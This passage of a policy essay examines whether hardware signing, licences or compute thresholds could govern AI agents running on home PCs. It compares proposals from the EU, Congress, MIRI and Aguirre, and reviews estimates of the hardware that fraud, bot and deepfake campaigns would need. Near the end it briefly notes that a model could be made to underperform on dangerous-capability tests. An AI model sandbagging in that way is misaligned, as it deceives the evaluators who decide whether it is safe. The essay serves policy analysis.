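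Sony's PlayStation 3 is a closer match for a personal computer. Early versions let owners install Linux, and the US Air Force built a supercomputer from well over a thousand of the consoles. Sony removed the Linux option in a 2010 update. Owners who refused the update kept Linux but lost access to online games. The Air Force's machines did not need Sony's network, so they could continue as before. A maker can therefore remove a function from a device it has already sold, but mainly when the owner wants something the maker still provides. The user of an offline agent may want nothing more from the maker.

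Locked devices don't show that governments could lock PCs the same way. Apple and Nintendo design the hardware and operating system and run the store, and their customers knew about the restrictions when they bought the device. A PC combines parts and programs from many companies, and people buy it partly because it will run whatever they install.

### Copy protection for films

The film industry has spent three decades trying to control what people do with files on their own machines. The first DVD players went on sale in 1996, and a program that removed the discs' protection appeared in 1999. Blu-ray discs came out in 2006 with stronger protection, but people extracted the first keys in less than a year. The industry could block leaked keys on new discs, but people kept finding others. Streaming services now send their best picture quality mainly to devices with protection built into the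 hardware. Most customers accept this, but copies still reach the internet quickly because one person with a successful copy can supply everyone else.

Open-weight models are harder to control, because their makers publish them without any protection. A control on model weights would have to stop machines from running files that people already have.

The industry also tried this with Blu-ray. Since 2012, new players have had to detect an inaudible mark in a film's soundtrack and mute the sound if the disc is an unauthorized copy. This works on licensed players, but a computer running software that doesn't check for the mark plays the film normally. Similarly, if only some processors checked models, a model that failed the check would probably still run on the others.

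Copy protection can also block people who follow the rules. A PC needed Intel's SGX to play the newest type of Blu-ray disc with official software. After years of security flaws in SGX, Intel dropped it from its new consumer processors in 2021. People with these new PCs could then play the discs they had paid for only by using unofficial software, which did not require SGX.

### What partial control could achieve

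Supporters of hardware controls don't need to claim that the controls would stop everyone. A realistic proposal would exempt older machines and, from some date in the 2030s, require new processors to run large models at full speed only with signed software. The machine would check the software itself, so its owner would not need a connection or a monthly licence.

Such a rule would involve few companies. NVIDIA accounted for 90% of the desktop graphics cards shipped in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. AMD, Intel and Apple make most of the other processors that could run a capable agent on a PC, and they depend on a handful of factories. HardverFokusz.hu reports that 93.57% of the machines in Steam's survey run Windows. If a few large markets agreed on the rule, makers would probably prefer a single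 worldwide design to separate versions.

Most buyers would probably accept a computer that runs only signed agents, as they have accepted similar limits on consoles and phones. They would use whatever signed assistant came with the computer, and only hobbyists willing to buy an old graphics card or tolerate slow performance would run unsigned agents. Old cards would gradually become scarcer, and the best new agents might be too large for them.

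Hardware controls on personal machines look much more promising against careless use by millions of people than against one skilled person who could do great harm. If the danger comes from millions of people casually running badly supervised agents, a control that stops nine in ten of them removes most of it. The remaining tenth matters far more if one skilled person could do great harm, and it would include the people most determined to get around the rule.

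The plan also depends on companies agreeing on which models to sign. Some of the best models for personal machines come from Alibaba's Qwen team. An American list of approved models would have to include or exclude a Chinese competitor's models, and either choice would cause a trade dispute.

### Privacy, security and the open computer

A chip that reported what it was computing would take away much of the privacy that people such as the survey researchers in Nixon and colleagues' paper want from a local agent. Ansari sees monitoring individual queries as closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and thinks it is unresolved whether European privacy law would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement.

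A local signature check largely avoids this objection because it doesn't need to send anything. Licences are harder to defend. Unless the system keeps machines anonymous, the authority can learn from regular renewals that a particular machine is in use, even if the renewals contain no information about the work. In the April paper, Ansari describes perfect privacy and perfect verification as fundamentally in tension.

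The security objection also applies most strongly to licences. An authority that can stop hundreds of millions of machines is an attractive target for attackers, as NVIDIA argued about kill switches. Some of this risk already exists, as defenders of licences can point out, because Microsoft and Apple send updates to as many devices and someone who stole their signing keys could do enormous damage. But a PC that needed a monthly licence might also stop working if the licensing service went down for a month, which doesn't happen when Microsoft's update service is down.

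Other governments might object to American companies controlling their citizens' computers. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as violating their sovereignty. Sharing control among several governments would reduce this concern. Strict rules could also help chipmakers that aren't bound by them. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which overly strict controls speed up the growth of a rival country's own chip industry. A country that didn't adopt the rules could sell unrestricted processors to anyone, and a graphics card is easy to carry across a border.

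Signing would also give whoever runs it power over competitors. A company that rents out models in data centres has little reason to approve free ones that customers can run at home. Ansari reports warnings that central control over computing could favour established AI firms and be misused by oppressive governments. An independent body could handle approvals, with deadlines and a right of appeal. But European law has been moving away from central control over software. Since 2024 it has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU.

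The hardest objection is that a PC is a general-purpose computer. It can run any program its owner writes, and a program that runs a language model consists mostly of multiplications and additions. Ansari cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it as a general capability would require control over all such computing. Mueller calls that unrealistic at best. The argument goes too far if it is used against every control, because a rule can make a common use inconvenient without making it impossible. It is much stronger against a rule that has to work on every machine.

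Developers need computers that run unsigned code to write and test phone apps, even if phones suggest that other people can live without general-purpose computers. A signing rule for PCs would therefore need an exception for programmers, students and scientists. There are tens of millions of them, and they would have to be able to experiment with models as well as ordinary programs. Coding is also what local agents currently do best, so the exception would cover many of the people most likely to run one.

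## Where proposals draw the line, and the case for leaving personal machines out

Most proposals for limiting AI would not restrict an individual personal computer. They limit the size of a computing cluster or the amount of computation used to train a model, and very few homes have enough hardware to reach either limit. Some writers defend this exemption as sensible, while others think it becomes more dangerous as small models improve.

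### Training thresholds in Europe and Congress

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari compares this threshold with the 10²⁶ set by a revoked US executive order and with the UK's less formal approach. He finds that none of the three attaches any duty to inference. The AI Act's duties on users also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

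Fine-tuning can in principle make someone a developer under the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computation used to train the original model. If Qwen3.8-27B took 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, as estimated earlier, the threshold is about 8 × 10²³. The day-long fine-tuning run in the earlier example took 8 × 10¹⁸, so a home user would need about 100,000 such runs to reach it.

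American bills mostly set the line at 10²⁶ operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model above that threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later "substantial modification", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A model with 27 billion parameters would have to train on more than 600 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, about 40 times as many as in the Qwen estimate.

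Home fine-tuning of such a model is therefore far outside the bill. If a developer published a much larger model, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the answer would be less clear. Even a small fine-tuning run would start from a total above the threshold, so whether the bill covered the owner would depend on what counts as substantial.

The bill went to House committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Its requirements depend on the developer's size (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier federal draft added a minimum revenue for developers, a second test that would also exclude almost every hobbyist. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) compares that draft with state laws that use the same 10²⁶ threshold. California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act place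 duties only on developers (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*).

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and by December 4 there were two other major proposals in Congress, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Both focus on companies, so they would probably not cover inference and fine-tuning at home, but the MONITOR Act's approval requirement could affect which models people can download.

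### Sixteen H100s in household terms

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose much stricter limits because they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban further training above 10²³ operations for models that already exist when the agreement starts.

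They would also require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a registered facility that inspectors can visit. The limit applies to both computing power and memory. The number of gaming cards that stays within it is:

cards allowed = 16 × H100 figure ÷ gaming card figure, rounded down

| Measure | 16 H100 chips | One RTX 5090 | Cards allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 15,824 trillion | 209.5 trillion | 75 |
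| Memory | 1,280 GB | 32 GB | 40 |
| Operations per second × bits, at the card's 4-bit rate | 253,184 trillion | 6,704 trillion | 37 |

The last row is included because the draft also defines computing power as speed multiplied by the number of bits, without saying which number format to use. Either way, the limit is about 40 cards. That many would cost $80,000 at launch prices and draw 23 kilowatts at their rated 575 watts each, the full capacity of about thirteen American household circuits.

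Apple computers could reach the memory limit much sooner if unified memory counts. Geerling's four linked Macs had 1.5 TB of it, which is over the limit, and three of the new 512 GB Mac Studios would also exceed it. The twelve modified RTX 4090 cards described earlier have only 576 GB in total and would be allowed. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to spare hobbyists, so they might want to count unified memory differently.

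Ordinary home fine-tuning is also outside the agreement. The day-long run uses less than a thousandth of the 10²² operations that trigger monitoring. A single RTX 5090 would need about three years to reach that threshold, and 40 cards about a month.

The agreement would still limit the training of models that people run on personal computers. If the estimate for Qwen3.8-27B is right, training it took more than twice the computation that the agreement would allow. Scher and colleagues think it infeasible to stop people from using the copies they already have, but the agreement would bar developers from training a successor on the same scale.

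Scher and colleagues don't want to monitor consumer computers. They doubt it would be possible and call it "certainly not morally desirable". But they warn that if someone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well.

### Aguirre's two sets of rules

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes much higher limits on computing power. It would cap the operations that go into any model output at 10²⁷ and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ operations per second. Reporting would start at 10²⁵ operations or 10¹⁸ per second. Reaching 10¹⁸ per second would take nearly 4,800 RTX 5090 cards at their 16-bit rate. Aguirre says the caps are for people who create or host models, not for end users. Someone running an agent at home is both a host and a user, but the limits are so high that this hardly matters.

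Aguirre counts the computation from a model's earlier training more strictly than the laws do. A fine-tuned model's total includes all the computation used to train the original, and a distilled model's total also includes its teacher's. If Qwen trained its largest model on 15 trillion tokens and distilled Qwen3.8-27B from it, the smaller model's total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just enough to require reporting.

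Aguirre's other rules could affect home agents much more, because they depend on what a model can do. A developer would need approval before training a model that is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Before deploying it, the developer would have to show that it is safe and has a kill switch nobody can remove.

Some models that run on gaming cards may already meet that description. Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it carry out many-step tasks, and a harness makes a model do this. He gives GPT-4 as an example of strong generality and OpenAI's o3 as an example of strong intelligence, and Qwen's 35-billion-parameter model comes close to o3 on Epoch AI's index. A developer could hardly build a permanent kill switch into a file that anyone can edit. Aguirre's plan would therefore not restrict gaming cards, but it might stop companies from publishing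 the best models that run on them.

### Export rules and gaming cards

US export rules are the only limit discussed here that directly affects a gaming card. Under the version the Commerce Department issued in October 2023, a chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is exempt if it scores below 4,800. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704, so NVIDIA designed a slower version for China, the RTX 5090D.

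These export controls cover shipments to certain countries, not what owners do with their cards. They also leave out a lot of useful hardware. Puri notes that they don't apply to NVIDIA's older V100 data-centre chip, Apple's M2 Ultra or any of the MacBook chips in the study.

| Rule or proposal | Where the line is | Home inference | Home fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations | Outside | Outside, unless it takes about a third of the original computation |
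| FRONTIER Act (July version) | 10²⁶ training operations | Outside | Outside for models that fit on a gaming card |
| MIRI draft agreement | 16 H100-equivalents; training monitored above 10²² operations | Outside, up to about 40 RTX 5090 cards | Outside below 10²² operations |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations in total and 10²⁰ per second, plus tests of ability | Outside the caps, but the model may need approval | The same |
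| US export rules (2023) | A score of 4,800 for gaming cards | Outside | Outside |

### Counting agents

Leaving personal machines out makes sense if the danger comes mainly from the best models or from huge numbers of agents working together. An RTX 5090 would need about 32,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so nobody will pretrain a frontier model on one. The models it can run are roughly 6 to 12 months behind the best, which gives defenders some time to prepare.

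It also can't run many agents at once. The 40-turn task from earlier ends with a history of 88,000 tokens, which takes up 2.9 GB in an 8-bit cache. The number of such agents that fit is:

agents at once = (memory − weights − other uses) ÷ cache per agent

The RTX 5090 has 34.4 GB of memory and an H100 has 85.9 GB, in the decimal gigabytes used for file sizes. Once the 17 GB version of Qwen3.8-27B is loaded and 3 GB is set aside for other uses, the RTX 5090 has room for about five agents and the H100 for 22. The agents would run at similar speeds, at most about 57 tokens per second each on the RTX 5090 and 42 on the H100. The table extends these figures to larger groups of chips, using the earlier estimate that about 3 million Steam users have a 24 GB card.

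| Hardware | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| One 24 GB gaming card | 2 |
| One RTX 5090 | 5 |
| 40 RTX 5090 cards, about the most that MIRI's limit allows | 200 |
| A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips | 2.2 million |
| All 24 GB cards on Steam | 6 million |

One data centre can run 440,000 times as many agents as one RTX 5090, and on better models. Controls on data centres would therefore cover any plan that needs thousands of coordinated agents. The 24 GB cards could together run more agents than the data centre, but they belong to millions of people with different aims. This makes them much less dangerous than a data centre under one operator, unless someone uses malware to take over a large number of them.

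The case for exempting personal machines is weakest for harms that need only a few agents. Two hundred agents working day and night could do a great deal of hacking, and a single agent may be enough for some kinds of fraud.

### Harmful campaigns on one chip

Puri tested how much hardware some harmful campaigns would need, basing each one on a real case or a common type of crime:

- a scam in 2015 that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million, modelled as about ten emails to each of 1,000 employees
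- a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum
- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail
- a phone call in which a cloned voice has to answer within a second or two

Puri broke each campaign down into pieces of text, images and audio, then used a V100 to measure the computing power and memory traffic that small models needed to produce them. A simulation repeatedly varied factors such as post length and model size, up to 30 billion parameters. To allow for what the simulation left out, Puri multiplied the upper estimates by ten and divided the lower ones by ten.

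A single V100 or M2 Ultra could handle most of the estimated ranges. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could handle even the highest estimates. Puri concludes that nearly all the campaigns would be easy to run on consumer hardware.

This looks even easier on a newer card. The tweets in Puri's simulation, which cover several weeks, total between 2.5 and 10 million tokens. An RTX 5090 could generate them in 40 minutes to 2.7 hours at the 1,029 tokens per second that gittensor-model-hub measured for 16 simultaneous requests.

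But producing the material is only part of a campaign. The simulation doesn't include creating thousands of accounts and keeping them from being blocked. Puri also assumes the email scammers already have access to the company's accounts. And matching the number of tweets doesn't show that the tweets would change anyone's vote.

Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough, but there is some evidence that they are. In one study Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In two others, people recognized fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. None of the campaigns tests whether a small model can carry out a long task by itself, so the results are better evidence about mass-produced deception than about autonomous agents.

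### Ordinary work needs as much computing

A government could respond by lowering its thresholds to cover these campaigns. Puri argues that this would disrupt a lot of legitimate work, because five ordinary uses of AI each need more computation than any of the campaigns. Puri's own figures don't fully support that. The table compares the five uses with the Brexit campaign, calculated from Puri's assumptions at two operations per parameter for each token.

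| Work | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 employees | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognizing objects during four hours of driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| **Writing the tweets for the Brexit campaign** | **10,000 to 600,000** |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a system that recommends adverts | 1 million to 10 million |

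The figures in the first two rows are far lower than the range for the tweets, but both are probably too low. For the email, Puri multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Correcting this would raise the figure to about 10,000 trillion operations, the bottom of the range for the tweets. The call-centre figure works out to fewer than 200 million operations per second of speech, which is very little even for a small speech model.

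With these corrections, the amounts of computation needed for ordinary and harmful work overlap, but ordinary work doesn't always need more. Puri's main point still holds, because a limit on computation low enough to stop the tweets would also stop most protein research. It would affect games too. The game in the earlier example, which used a fifth of an RTX 5090's peak rate, would take between four minutes and four hours to perform as many operations as the whole Brexit campaign.

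Supporters of compute limits can reply that these limits at least stop attackers from scaling up. Puri accepts this for drone swarms and mass surveillance, where more computing power directly means more harm. The argument is less convincing for a deadly pathogen, which an attacker might design with very little computing power.

### Why a fixed line protects less each year

A limit on hardware can stay the same while the models below it improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to fall just as fast:

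| Years after the agreement | Limit in H100-equivalents | The same speed in RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 76 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

After four years, the limit would be below a single gaming card. A sudden advance could make that happen sooner. According to the same research, the invention of the transformer, the design behind most language models, brought a 7.2-fold saving, or about two years of ordinary progress.

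This is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research into more efficient training, though they admit such bans are normally a bad idea. The ban might not cover work like PrismML's compression, which reduces the memory needed to run a model rather than the computation needed to develop one, so home agents could still improve somewhat.

Aguirre expects the same problem. As hardware gets faster, a fixed cap would cover smaller and smaller clusters and eventually single graphics processors. Better algorithms might require a lower cap or make computing power a largely irrelevant measure. Governments would then have to choose between leaving more capable machines exempt and extending controls into homes, where they would be hard to enforce.

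Lawmakers may also be slow to move a threshold. A September 2025 bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition of the advanced systems it covers, but Congress would have to approve the new definition, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Another criticism is that training computation is a poor measure of what a model can do. Ansari cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay below a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more computation at inference. As an example of the last, Ansari suggests that a model that makes many attempts might need 10²⁴ training operations to reach a capability that requires 10²⁶ in a model that answers once.

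Someone at home can make many attempts at a task by leaving the computer on. An RTX 5090 could make 100 five-minute attempts in a little over eight hours, though this helps only if there is a test to identify which attempts worked. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for finding models that need a closer look, but not sufficient by themselves.

### Measures that don't depend on hardware

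All of these authors propose other measures besides limits on hardware:

- Puri suggests testing models for dangerous abilities and restricting access to those that have them, though a developer could make a model do badly on purpose.
- Puri also suggests using AI for defence, for example to detect cloned voices or repair software flaws before attackers find them.
- Filters and watermarks could block or label harmful output, but the user of an open-weight model may be able to remove them.
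- Puri's last suggestion is to make society harder to attack, by teaching people to recognize deception and guarding the materials an attacker would need.
- Scher and colleagues would check their research ban through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers.
- Aguirre would make those who create or operate the most dangerous systems liable for any harm, even if they were not careless, but models below a compute threshold could qualify for ordinary liability.
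- Ansari reviews proposals for cloud companies to check their customers' identities, which would affect home users only when they rent extra computing power.

Better defences for likely targets are the best response to agents run on home computers, because they work even if nobody knows who is running the agent. But they take time and money, and Puri warns that many organizations lack the resources to protect themselves.
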